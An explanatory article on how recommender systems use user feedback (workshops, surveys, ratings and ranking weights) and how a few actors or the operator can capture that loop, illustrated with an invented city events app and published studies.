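# Community feedback in deployed recommender systems: how it keeps them aligned with users, and what happens when a few actors control it

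## What is a community feedback loop in a recommender system?

A community feedback loop is a repeated cycle in which the operator of a recommender system collects users' responses, combines them and uses them to change the system, which users then respond to again. A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, usually by predicting how the user will respond. Music services, video platforms, news apps, online shops and social networks all run such systems. The operator is the organisation that runs the system and can change its model, data and goals. Some operators use workshops, surveys and rating buttons to find out whether users are content with what they see, then change the system based on the responses.

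### How a recommender produces a list

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) describes, in simplified form, the basic design that most commercial recommenders share. The system starts with a pool of items, sometimes billions, and moderation removes those that break the operator's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast, rough filter picks out candidates, typically a few hundred to a few thousand. A slower model scores each candidate, and the highest-scoring ones go to the top. Many systems then adjust the list as a whole, for instance to avoid ten items in a row on the same topic. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced this process on the social network X (formerly Twitter) through code that the company released in 2025. It reports that the filter gathers some 1,700 posts each time a user opens the main timeline.

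The score itself has two ingredients. A trained model estimates, for each candidate, the probability that the user will click, like, reply, watch to the end and so on. A formula then combines these probabilities into one number, in the simplest case by a weighted sum:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one kind of response, and each w is the value that the operator attaches to that response. The formula is the ranking objective, which the system tries to maximize when it orders items. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts, from the weights, which are a judgement by the platform. An engineer can check a forecast against what users later did, but can't use that data to settle whether a reply ought to count for more than a like. In the weights that X published for its 2023 system,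 a reply counted 13.5 and a like 0.5, so one expected reply was worth 27 expected likes. The weights X published in August 2026 put a reply at 5.0.

After showing the list, the system logs which items it showed, in what position, and what the user did. Engineers use these logs to retrain the model, fitting it again on newer data, often on a fixed schedule. Retraining updates the model's forecasts, but the weights given to those forecasts in the ranking stay the same unless somebody decides to change them.

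### What clicks and ratings reveal

The logs hold mostly implicit feedback, which is behaviour read as preference, such as clicks, viewing time and skips. Explicit feedback is what users say when asked or when they use a control, such as a star rating, a survey answer or a "not interested" button. Implicit feedback is plentiful but ambiguous. A click may be an accident, a purchase may be a gift, and a user may seem to ignore an item that was never shown to them (*Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems*, 2025). Explicit feedback is clearer, but few people give it, and those who do tend to be more expressive.

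Researchers classify some explicit and implicit feedback differently. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection* counts a "like" as explicit, whereas Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, count it as implicit. Drawing on interviews with 34 active users of Chinese platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, they also describe people who skip or click on purpose, expecting the system to adjust. They call this intentional implicit feedback. In a log, a skip meant as feedback may look the same as one made out of boredom.

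A deeper problem is that people do things they would rather not do. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has finished the crisps. The host may kindly refill the bowl when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Their model splits the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, there is a fixed probability that the reflective self has had enough and will gain nothing from later items. But if an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop.

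Suppose the reflective self has had enough after ten items on average, and nine in ten items appeal to the impulsive self. Once sated, the user carries on until an item without that appeal comes along, which adds nine items on average, so the session lasts nineteen items instead of ten. The log records nearly twice the use, but the user has gained nothing from the extra items and lost the time. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform aims only to improve the user's welfare, and it still goes wrong because it treats behaviour as preference.

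Asking people is the obvious remedy, and for some purposes it may be the only one. *Recommended Selves* (2026) describes a person who falls for celebrity clickbait but would prefer not to be someone who does. The essay holds that behavioural data cannot reveal this kind of preference about one's own preferences. But people find it hard to describe their preferences accurately, as *Compass* (2026), a work on aligning social media feeds, notes. Their answers also change with the wording of the question, and they tend to give answers that make them look good.

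Clicks and survey answers are both proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for something harder to measure, in this case what the user wants on reflection. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) suggest one way to get closer to this, which is to show users a summary of the past month's recommendations and of their own use, and give them time to think about it before asking how well it matches their goals.

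### One turn of the loop in an invented events app

In this example, a city's culture office runs an app for concerts, plays, exhibitions and readings. The example and all its figures are invented. The app lists 900 events for the coming month. When a resident opens it, a filter picks 200 candidates and the app shows the ten with the highest scores. At first, the score is the predicted probability that the resident will open the event's page. The office retrains the prediction model every Monday on the last eight weeks of logs.

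In March the office holds an evening workshop in a library for twenty-four residents, with staff and paper mock-ups of the app. The residents complain that the app keeps showing them arena shows and hardly ever a small event in the outer districts. One of them says the list should favour events people are glad they went to.

To turn that wish into a number the ranking formula can use, the office sends a one-question survey to 2,000 people who booked through the app: "Was the evening worth your time?" Three hundred reply. An engineer uses their replies and logged behaviour to train a model that estimates how likely any resident is to attend any event and afterwards answer yes. Predicting survey answers for people who never received the survey is common in the industry, according to Stray, Halevy and colleagues.

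Next the office changes the ranking objective. The new score is the probability that a resident opens the page plus w times the probability that they go and answer yes. For one resident, an arena show has probabilities of 0.30 and 0.05, and a reading in a suburban bookshop has 0.10 and 0.12. The arena show ranked first under the old objective. With w set at 4, it scores 0.50 and the reading scores 0.58, so the reading ranks first. With w set at 2, the scores are 0.40 and 0.34, so the arena show stays first. The reading overtakes the show when w is just under 2.9. Nobody at the workshop discussed this number, and an engineer who chose 2 could truthfully report that the app now takes the survey into account, even though the order of these two events would not change for this resident.

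The office picks 4 and retrains the forecasting models on Monday. Residents then see a different list, and more of them open the pages of readings, partly because readings now appear where they look. Those clicks enter the logs, and eight weeks later the training data consist entirely of responses to the changed list. Residents who come to the next workshop, in autumn, will have spent half a year using an app that the spring workshop helped to shape.

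Large platforms follow much the same steps, usually without the library. In the cases that Stray, Vendrov and colleagues collected, designers identified a concept such as clickbait or healthy conversation, turned it into a procedure for labelling or measuring items, and adjusted the ranking to produce more or less of it. Users seldom took part. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual division of labour, in which designers come up with the ideas and users mainly evaluate them, often without knowing it, when a company tests a new version on some users.

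### Aligned with whom?

A recommender is aligned to the degree that it does what its users, on reflection, want from it. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues use a broader definition that also includes the goals of the system's designers and of society as a whole. The narrower definition is easier to test, but it leaves out other people with a stake in the recommendations. Under it, a recommender whose concert suggestions delight every user counts as aligned even if the concerts keep everyone who lives beside the hall awake.

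*De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) lists the groups with a stake in a recommender system, and the list fits the events app well. Consumers, here the residents, receive the recommendations. Providers, here the bands, theatres and galleries, supply the items. Upstream stakeholders, such as a playwright who earns royalties from a production, contribute to those items but list nothing in the app. Downstream stakeholders, such as children whose parents pick the Sunday outing, are affected by consumers' choices. The operator, here the culture office, has its own aims, perhaps full houses or more tourists. Third parties are people affected by the system without using it, such as the concert hall's neighbours, or bodies with a duty to oversee it, such as an agency that enforces equality law.

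These groups have conflicting interests. When the suburban reading moves up, the arena's promoter loses exposure, which is how often an item is shown, not how often it is chosen. Burke and colleagues describe a similar conflict in a hypothetical music service, whose operator earns more by favouring popular artists while lesser-known ones struggle to find an audience. The operator and the user can also want different things from a single session. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes a listener who opens a music service at work to hear something calm, while the platform profits from whatever keeps the music playing longest. Residents also disagree among themselves, so there is no single answer to "what users want" until someone chooses how to combine their preferences.

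### Six decisions that control the loop

Control of a feedback loop comes down to six decisions. In the invented app, the culture office made all of them.

| Decision | What the office did | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to invite | Took the first 24 residents who answered a notice in the app | Drawn names from the city's register, which would also reach people who have never opened the app |
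| What to ask | "Was the evening worth your time?" | "What kept you from going out this month?" |
| How to weigh the answers | Counted every reply equally and set w at 4 | Given each district equal weight, or set w at 2 and left the arena show on top |
| What to retrain | The forecasting models | The candidate filter as well, since an event that the filter drops never receives a score |
| Who judges the result | Its own staff, by the share of yes answers | A panel of residents and venues with access to the figures |
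| Who can stop or reverse a change | The head of the office, at any time | A published rule that restores the old weight if yes answers fall for two months |

An operator can invite the whole city to take part and still make every other decision in private. The middle rows are easy to overlook because they look technical. Stray, Halevy and colleagues observe that the people who define a recommender's metrics have considerable influence over what it does, and that product teams typically choose those metrics. On stopping and reversing changes, they describe companies that set numerical "guardrails", which limit how far any later change may reduce a measure that an earlier change was meant to improve. Without such a limit, a new team with a new target can unknowingly undo the result of a workshop.

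### Three ways the loop can fail

The loop can measure the wrong thing even if every reply is honest and the office counts them all correctly. The culture office sent its question only to people who had booked, which left out residents who stayed at home because every ticket cost 60 euros. The share of yes answers can therefore rise while the list remains useless to anyone short of money.

The app can also learn from its own effects. Suppose it happens to place jazz near the top for a week in May. Residents open jazz pages because those pages are in front of them, the Monday retraining raises the forecasts for jazz, and the app shows more of it. By July, residents seem to love jazz, judging by the logs. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) lists three explanations that are hard to tell apart here: the system has learned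 something about its users, the users have changed, or the system has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score.

Finally, a few actors can decide the outcome. For example, a choral society could fill ten of the 24 workshop seats and ask its members to answer the survey, which would move choir concerts up everyone's list. Even if no group organises, the head of the office could quietly lower w to 2. Both are forms of capture, in which a few people or the operator steer a process meant to serve many.

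Fixing one of these failures may not fix the others. A survey that also reached people who had not booked would reveal the problem with the 60-euro tickets, but the choral society could still fill it in as diligently as the old one. Limiting the number of seats per organisation would restrain the choral society but would not solve the problem with the jazz.

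## What can workshops change in a recommender already in use?

The spring workshop in the invented events app led to one new term in the ranking formula, but workshop participants can also question what the app is for, how it describes events, which data it uses and what it leaves out. Because participants don't write the code, they depend on developers who never had the complaint to understand it and make the right change. Workshops and interviews reveal needs that click logs miss, but there is little evidence that cultural recommenders served their users better as a result.

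### What happens at a workshop

These workshops draw on participatory design, which began in Scandinavia in the 1960s as a way to involve workers in planning their jobs and workplaces, according to Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) in *WeBuildAI*. Ekstrand and colleagues recount that early projects supported trade unions and aimed to give workers some influence over the technology they had to use. Until the mid-1990s, the central question was who had the power to make which decisions, a question that current discussions often overlook.

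Designers have since taken the methods into healthcare, public administration and city planning. They usually hold workshops in a setting unfamiliar to both designers and users, so that neither side has an advantage. People tell stories about how they use a system, sketch storyboards, or rearrange paper mock-ups. With a mock-up, a resident who has never heard of a ranking objective can move the card for a poetry reading from the bottom of the list to the top and explain why.

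Some workshops start from abstract values instead. *Project HERMES*, an undated account by the Slovak research institute KInIT, describes one such procedure for recommenders. The team first sorted the groups involved by how strongly a system affects their values and how much influence they have over its design. It prioritized those with much at stake and little representation. Participants then rated 31 values on a five-point scale, which produced a top ten for each group, and discussed scenarios in which those values conflicted.

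Workshops can also start from a diary of specific failures. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) studied researchers who use large language models as assistants. Two weeks before the workshop, the team sent participants a form for recording moments when a response didn't fit the situation. Each entry covered what the person was trying to do, where the output went wrong, what they did about it and whether that helped. Participants experienced misalignment less as a breach of ethics than as an unexpected response, or as a task or social exchange that broke down. The same form would work for bad recommendations, and the finding is a reason to use it, because users who only rate "fairness" four out of five tell designers very little about what to fix.

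### From a complaint to a changed list

To turn workshop results into something an engineer can build, KInIT translated values into norms, norms into design requirements, and those requirements into technical solutions. The invented app shows what can be lost between these steps.

Suppose a resident reads from her diary at the culture office's autumn workshop and says the app keeps sending her to places she can't get home from. It has put the same theatre at the top of her list three times this month, but the plays end at 11 pm and her last tram leaves at 10:40. She also doesn't like waiting alone at that stop.

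A member of staff records the value as "accessibility" on a card, leaving out the lonely tram stop the participant mentioned. The norm becomes "The app should favour events that people can leave by public transport." The participant was talking about herself, but the norm covers everyone because the app holds no data on who owns a car. For the design requirement, an engineer decides that an event qualifies if a tram or bus leaves nearby within thirty minutes of the end. Nobody at the workshop suggested that limit, and the participant might have chosen ten minutes.

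The technical solution could be a metric, a data label or a constraint. With a metric, staff would track the share of listed events that qualify. With a label, venues would enter an end time and residents would see a "tram home" tag. With a constraint, at least six of the ten events on every list would have to qualify. The office picks the constraint because it guarantees a visible result.

Of the 900 events, 360 have no end time. Most of these are readings and small concerts whose organisers skip that field, and the engineer's code treats them as not qualifying. The spring workshop wanted to see more of these events, but they now compete for four places instead of ten. Checking the share of qualifying events won't reveal the problem, because the rule keeps that share at 60 per cent or more.

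Ekstrand and colleagues warn that designers can lose crucial nuances at this stage because the people who hold them find them too obvious to mention. They point to a remedy that Smith and colleagues tried in 2024 with people who provide the profiles and posts on dating sites and social media. After designers wrote mathematical definitions of fairness, the researchers took these back to focus groups for discussion and encouraged participants to formalise their own. In the events app, reading the tram rule aloud to the same residents and a few venue owners might be enough. A bookseller, for example, would probably ask what happens if she leaves the end time blank.

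That check only helps complaints that become draft rules. In the HERMES workshops, developers tended to focus on values they could operationalise, such as transparency and accuracy, and often struggled with broader social concerns. This is only an observation, as KInIT gives no participant numbers and names no system that changed as a result. Still, it suggests that a complaint about tram times is more likely to be acted on than one about loneliness, regardless of which matters more to users.

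### Who gets to decide

In the usual development cycle, as Ekstrand and colleagues describe it, users come in late and mostly evaluate what designers have already devised. Designers first spot an opportunity, perhaps through user studies or because of a contract, and test several versions on existing data. They may show an early version to a small group of users before the test on live users. By the time most users see the new version, the only question left is whether it beats the old one on a measure that someone else chose.

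Ekstrand and colleagues propose instead that users, providers and other affected people join the design team. The team first defines the problem, without assuming that a recommender will solve it. For the resident with the tram, the answer might be an earlier curtain or a later tram, which no change to the ranking would produce. If the team chooses a recommender, its members share authority over which data it uses, which items it admits, who can opt out and what the ranking objective contains. The users and other participants help design the tests and judge the results, and in the fullest version they have as much say as the designers over whether the system goes live. After launch, they keep reviewing it, using what they hear from other users.

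Engineers do more than record what participants ask for in this scheme, because somebody has to explain what is technically possible. Ekstrand and colleagues acknowledge that much of the groundwork is missing. Even experienced designers find recommender metrics hard to interpret. Some faults are also invisible in any single list. A resident can see that her own ten events are dull, but not that the app shows venues in one district half as often as the rest. Ekstrand and colleagues expect the approach to start with small systems and well-defined uses, which would suit a city events app better than a global video platform.

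Projects described as participatory differ greatly in how much power they give participants. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) set out a scale with four modes: consultation, inclusion, collaboration and ownership. Ekstrand and colleagues describe a similar scale with some different names, and the table draws on their descriptions. The examples come from the invented app.

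| Mode | What participants do | In the events app |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Give opinions or preferences, after which the designers decide | Residents comment on paper mock-ups |
| Inclusion | Contribute to some decisions within a process that the designers run | Residents help to word the survey question |
| Collaboration | Guide the design together with the designers, over repeated prototypes | Residents and engineers rewrite the tram rule over several months |
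| Ownership | Have at least an equal say over goals and outcomes | A residents' association commissions the app and can switch it off |

Letting residents choose between a weight of 2 and a weight of 4 might rank low on this scale, even if it looks generous. Delgado and colleagues report that critics call it "pseudo-participation" when people only select or evaluate options that others have fixed in advance. In their review of 80 research papers on participatory AI, most projects consulted people about particular settings and left the key decisions with the researchers. In interviews, twelve researchers who had written such papers said they wanted to hand over more power but ran short of time and money. All 80 papers described their approach as participatory, so ordinary product development probably ranks lower still.

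### Four cases, three of them cultural

Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Diversity in the Music Listening Experience*, interviewed fourteen listeners, most of them in focus groups of two or three. In an earlier study, all of them had compared lists of electronic music tracks and artists and picked the more diverse one. Newcomers to the genre relied on what they could hear, such as tempo, and one said that at some point everything sounded very similar. Listeners who knew the genre used that knowledge to sort tracks, and one admitted that liking the music biased their judgement. Most participants wanted diversity when exploring but found it distracting when they needed to concentrate.

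"More diverse recommendations" is a poor instruction for an engineer because a list that seems varied to an expert can seem monotonous to a beginner, and the same listener may want variety on Saturday but not on Monday morning. The interviews show this well, but no recommender changed because of them, so they count as consultation. The sample was also narrow, since everyone had a university degree and most came from Europe.

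An engineer did turn diversity into a formula at 1D Lab, a French company that runs a streaming service for independent music. Muhlenbach (2020), in *A Methodology for Ethics-by-Design AI Systems*, describes how the design began with a table. Its rows were listeners, artists, labels and the service itself, and its columns were values such as equity, diversity and trust. In the equity column, artists want the same chance of a recommendation regardless of popularity. The developers then built a measure of the distance between pieces of music, using text, sound, expert classifications and an experiment on how far apart listeners felt the pieces to be. They ran the distance through a curve known as the negative Mexican hat. In its standard form, with x as the distance on a chosen scale, the score is

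g(x) = (x² − 1) · e^(−x²/2)

An identical item scores −1. The score passes zero at x = 1, peaks at about x = 1.7 and falls back towards zero for very distant items. So a fan of trip hop would get dub or acid house, but neither more trip hop nor hard rock. The system moves the peak closer to what listeners know if they dislike the results, and further out if they have eclectic tastes.

This handles the difference between cautious and adventurous listeners, but not the difference between Saturday and Monday, because the setting varies by person and not by occasion. The system does less to meet the artists' wish in the table for an equal chance. To serve equity, it can steer the search towards regions of the music map whose artists get fewer recommendations, but favouring those artists doesn't guarantee everyone an equal chance. Muhlenbach reports no exposure figures that would show how large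 the effect is, and he describes no workshop in which artists or labels filled in their own rows. The listeners' experiment counts as consultation. If the developers wrote the artists' row themselves, it is a stand-in for participation, which Delgado and colleagues describe as a common shortcut.

*Social Inclusion in Curated Contexts* (Huang and Liem, 2022) describes how a public debate in 2015 led the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam to change a data label, the title of Simon Maris's portrait of a Black girl. A curator in the 1970s had given it a demeaning racial title. The museum formed a team from several departments, which renamed the painting "Young Woman with a Fan", removing the insult but leaving the sitter anonymous. In 2020, research in the Maris family archives revealed that her name was Isabella and she was twelve when she posed. The museum went on to revise other terms across its catalogue.

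This case did not involve a recommender, but one that matches items by their descriptions would use such wording as data. The public complained without being asked and staff made every decision afterwards, so this too is consultation at most. Still, it is the only one of the three cultural cases in which the record shows a specific complaint leading to a specific, lasting change, though replacing a title is much easier than agreeing on a weight.

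In the furthest-reaching case, Lee and colleagues worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit whose volunteers carry donated food to organisations that need it. Its algorithm allocates donations rather than recommending content. Sending food to the neediest organisation may mean a long drive for a volunteer, so somebody has to decide how to trade equity against efficiency. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built a small computational model of how they thought donations should be allocated. When a donation comes in, every model ranks the possible recipients. The Borda rule combines the rankings by giving each recipient points for its place in each one and adding them up. Staff see the resulting recommendations with an explanation.

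On historical data, this procedure distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs and considered the collective result fair. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in the managers' own decisions. Participants specified the rule themselves, so the project avoided the step at which the events app lost the tram stop. However, the test replayed old donations, so it couldn't show how donors and volunteers would respond to the new allocations. Lee and colleagues also note that the way a model is built may influence the beliefs participants express. Zent, Khadar and colleagues (2026), in *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment*, classify the project as collaboration.

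The donation approach would be hard to copy for concerts, because a donation goes to one of a few candidate recipients, whereas a playlist draws on millions of tracks and differs for each listener. None of the three cultural cases combines a workshop with a retrained recommender and a measured effect on users. Ekstrand and colleagues write that the field has few examples of how to design recommenders around values gathered from many perspectives.

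### Whom do twenty-four people represent?

A sceptical engineer would say that the shortage of cases matters little, because twenty-four residents who give up an evening to talk about an events app are unusual, and their views shouldn't outweigh the logs from everyone who uses it.

Research on recruitment supports the first half of that complaint. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, examined 37 AI projects that involved outside participants. Researchers usually did the recruiting, most often through organisations, and several projects didn't document how they found people. All five researchers interviewed for the study relied heavily on personal networks, and one said of recruitment that "a lot of it is vibes". They relied on these networks because cold calls often failed, funding was short, and some communities had learned to distrust universities. One interviewee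 conceded that relying on existing contacts means talking to the same people with the same interests. Kim and colleagues recruited in much the same way, by contacting ten researchers they already knew of, so the five interviews are better evidence of how the problem arises than of how common it is.

Recruiting through organisations favours people who are already organised. In the events app, the choral society has a mailing list and a secretary who answers emails, but residents who work nights have neither.

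A group of this size is fairly good for discovering problems but poor for counting opinions, which requires a large survey. Suppose the office draws 24 residents at random and half of them want the app to favour events near a late tram. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the whole city runs from roughly 30 to 70 per cent, which is too wide to be useful for setting a weight. Now suppose that one resident in twenty works nights. The chance that the group includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71 per cent, and one is enough to point out that the app lists almost nothing before noon. Self-selection makes the group worse for both purposes. If people volunteer instead, and night workers are half as likely as others to do so, the chance of including one falls to about 46 per cent.

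Logs do neither job well when the problem is that something is missing. They contain no clicks on a morning concert that nobody listed. Ekstrand and colleagues describe interviews in which American teachers said that they frequently couldn't find suitable nonfiction for their classes on Google and that search engines often led them to paywalled articles. The teachers wanted a tool that would filter texts by reading level and find free ones that fit the curriculum. A log of their searches would probably have shown steady interest in paywalled articles.

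Zent and colleagues point out that workshop participants mostly voice needs that fit their understanding of what is currently possible. A workshop can therefore miss options that no participant has imagined. Taking part also changes people's views. In a study of electronic music listeners, several said that it had made them notice how narrow their idea of the genre was. Supporters of deliberation count such learning as a benefit and object that polls ignore it. But people who have spent three evenings with an engineer no longer see the app as a casual user does, even if they were chosen at random.

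The sceptic's objection holds for any operator that lets a workshop decide how much weight something should get. It is much weaker against a workshop used to find problems the logs can't record, provided someone then checks how many other users share them.

Someone also has to maintain what the workshops produce. Three of the five researchers in the study by Kim and colleagues said the tools they had built for nonprofits were no longer in use after the hand-off. Projects ended, researchers moved to other universities, and some nonprofits changed how they collected data, which made the algorithm obsolete. A culture office that runs its own app avoids the hand-off, but it can still lose the one engineer who knows why the tram rule exists.

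### Working with communities that already exist

One way around the recruitment problem is to work with groups that already debate what they want. Zent and colleagues propose that developers test and correct models with online communities, whose members would act as partners rather than research subjects. They define a community by its shared identity and norms, so using the same software is not enough to form one. The residents who use the events app are therefore not a community, though a local jazz forum might be.

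Working with an existing community is attractive because much of what a workshop would produce is already there. Communities keep rules, guides and wikis that record how they settled earlier disputes, so an engineer can learn a good deal without asking for members' time. Members discuss changes in public, under their own moderators. Unlike participants in a one-off workshop, they stay around after a change and can report when a rule no longer makes sense. On Wikipedia, editors have already curated data, built models and audited the results for systems that rate the quality of edits.

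Most of the other examples in the proposal are hypothetical. In one, members of a mental health forum disagree about which posts its moderation software should remove. After a discussion, they decide that the software should warn readers about posts that describe past struggles and remove those that encourage harmful behaviour now. The researchers then add a model that detects whether a post is about the past or the present. This again loses part of what members meant, because people often tell old stories in the present tense, and a post about the past can still encourage somebody today.

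Working with a community doesn't solve the problem of representation either. Zent and colleagues acknowledge that discussion tends to amplify organisers and frequent contributors while members who only read go unheard, and that an open process lets in people who want to corrupt the data. The jazz forum's members could tell the culture office a lot about how the app describes jazz but very little about what other residents want to do on a Friday night.

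They also insist that a community must be free to refuse. In 2025, members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions, protested against an unauthorised experiment that had put AI-generated comments in their debates. The forum has since published guidelines for researchers, and some other Reddit communities, tired of being studied, no longer allow surveys.

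## How do surveys, ratings and user controls affect the ranking?

A workshop can uncover a problem, but an operator has to survey far more people to learn how many users share it, and most of those surveyed won't answer. Operators therefore predict the missing answers, as the culture office did in spring, and add the predictions to the ranking objective as another weighted term. Even a good survey question can have almost no effect on the ranking if the predictions are poor or the weight is small. Buttons such as "show less" affect the ranking more directly, but few people press them.

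### From a few answers to a prediction for everyone

An item-level survey asks users about one particular item, with a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" or a request for a star rating. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a day-long workshop for specialists from industry and academia. Five of the seven platforms represented there already used such surveys.

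Platforms usually choose at random whom to survey and about which item. This matters because a small share of users often produces most of the clicks, likes and button presses. Star ratings that anyone can leave at any time have the same weakness. If the invented events app had them, the ratings for a chamber concert would come mostly from people who love chamber music, and some might reflect unrelated problems such as parking.

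Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a system that uses surveys about Reels, Facebook's short videos. Every day Meta picks some viewing sessions at random and asks users, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", which they answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta weights the answers to correct for people who don't respond, reduces each one to a yes or a no, and trains a small model to predict the yes-or-no answer.

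The small model takes as inputs the main ranking model's existing predictions of users' behaviour. A few thousand survey answers a day are far too few to learn from scratch who likes what, but they may be enough to learn how those predictions relate to the answers, for instance that a video people watch to the end but never share tends to get a low rating.

Meta uses the predicted answer at two stages. In the final ranking, videos with high predicted interest get a modest boost and those with low predicted interest move down. Meta also uses the prediction to help choose the candidates for ranking, so a niche video is more likely to be scored at all.

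Before it had this model, Meta used rules of thumb to infer interest from behaviour. Users agreed with 48.3 per cent of the matches the rules identified and 63.2 per cent of those the model identified, so more than a third of the model's matches were still wrong. In a test on over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ratings fell by 6.84 per cent and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent. All these figures come from Meta. Because Meta trained the model on answers to the same survey question, the better ratings show that the system works as designed, but not that the question was a good one.

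Other evidence suggests that using predicted survey answers in ranking can affect what people view as well as how they answer later surveys. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" responses to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent, according to an internal document that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

For any single user, though, the predictions can be poor. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the model accounts for only about 4 per cent (0.2 squared) of the variation in answers. Over millions of recommendations this can still improve the average list, but it's not a reliable way to predict whether one resident would enjoy one play. Several platforms found that the same model worked better for some topics or users than for others,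 so they may need to collect extra answers where it does badly.

### What the weight decides

Suppose the culture office rewrites its ranking formula for the winter season so that the two weights add up to one:

S = (1 − w) · c + w · v

Here c is the predicted probability that a resident opens the event's page, and v is the predicted probability that the resident, if they attend, would call the evening worth their time. The w in this formula is a share between 0 and 1, so it isn't comparable with the 4 the office chose in spring.

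Item A, a comedy night, has a click probability of 0.30 and a "worth my time" probability of 0.20. Item B, a puppet show for adults, has probabilities of 0.20 and 0.50. A's score is then 0.30 − 0.10w, and B's is 0.20 + 0.30w.

| Survey weight w | Score of A | Score of B | Which leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.200 | A |
| 0.10 | 0.290 | 0.230 | A |
| 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.275 | Tie |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.350 | B |

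The order flips at w = 0.25, which is the click lead divided by the sum of the click and survey leads, 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.30). The same formula applies whenever one item leads on clicks and the other on survey answers. The forecasts are the same in every row of the table, so whoever sets w decides whether residents see the comedy night or the puppets first.

A large weight doesn't guarantee a large influence either. A weak prediction model tends to give nearly every item a value close to the average. Suppose v lies between 0.55 and 0.65 for almost all events, while c ranges from 0.05 to 0.40. With w at 0.5, the survey term can separate two events by at most 0.05, and the click term by as much as 0.175. Clicks would then determine most of the order, even if the office announced that residents' opinions count for half. To measure the survey term's actual influence, an engineer would have to remove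 it and count how many lists change.

Large platforms have no agreed method for choosing weights. Cunningham and colleagues explain that a full ranking formula often has hundreds of extra terms and adjustments, and that platforms want weights that keep users coming back over the long run. Testing even a few combinations takes many large, long experiments. Estimating the weights from ordinary logs is easier but less reliable, because the users and sessions that produce more of one response also differ in ways the logs don't record.

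The length of a test can change its result. Companies typically test a feature for one to two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks but had overtaken that of a comparison group after three months. When Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, their activity was higher after one month but lower after two years. Both cases involved quality scores for items, not survey answers, but a survey term that replaces tempting items with worthwhile ones could easily fail a two-week test too, because activity may fall before it rises.

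The effect of survey terms on retention is less certain. Multiple platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though others did not. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that survey terms help retention. Meta has since reported better retention from its Reels survey, but no outsider has access to that experiment.

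### Who answers, and how

Suppose the culture office sends its question to 1,000 people who booked from the inner districts and 1,000 from the outer ones, and 300 reply. Of these replies, 240 come from the inner districts, with 180 saying yes, and 60 come from the outer districts, with 24 saying yes. The raw result is 204 out of 300, or 68 per cent. Since the office asked equal numbers in both areas, it can give them equal weight by counting each inner reply as 0.625 and each outer reply as 2.5. The result falls to 57.5 per cent.

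Weighting replies this way is the usual remedy for non-response, but it works only if the people who replied resemble those in the same group who didn't. If outer residents who enjoyed themselves were more likely to reply, 57.5 per cent is still too high. Weighting also counts each of those 60 people as two and a half, so a few unusual answers can shift the total. Meta weights its replies in a similar way and still lists bias in survey sampling among the problems it has to solve.

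These errors affect the ranking. Suppose satisfied puppet fans were especially likely to answer the survey, so the predicted probability that item B is "worth my time" is 0.50 when the true probability is 0.35. B should then overtake A only when w exceeds 0.40. An office that has set w at 0.30 ranks B first, although accurate predictions would put A first.

People who respond to surveys often rate items too highly. Several participants in the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues said it was hard to get anything other than a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is a low bar, and in practice the answers don't separate somewhat worthwhile items from very worthwhile ones. YouTube addressed this by offering mostly positive options, ranging from "not good" through "good" and "very good" to "absolutely outstanding".

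Some people give survey answers that make them look good. They may not like to admit that a post made them angry, for example, so survey designers sometimes ask whether it would make other people angry. Platforms have often found significant differences between answers to the two questions. But the indirect question measures what users believe about others. A resident who was bored by the opera might still guess that other people would find it worthwhile.

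A survey's effect on the ranking also depends on what it asks. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, all at Meta, proposes asking users whether they intend to return to the platform for similar content. That question suits a company that needs people to come back, but it is further from what users want on reflection, because someone can intend to return to a feed they would rather give up. Cunningham and colleagues note that an operator can try wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the question "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

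Even a well-chosen survey question can stop serving its purpose once the ranking depends on it. The culture office began asking whether an evening was worthwhile because residents wanted to see small events in the outer districts. But a familiar musical with comfortable seats will also steadily get yes answers. As the formula favours such evenings, the share of yes answers can rise while the bookshop readings disappear again.

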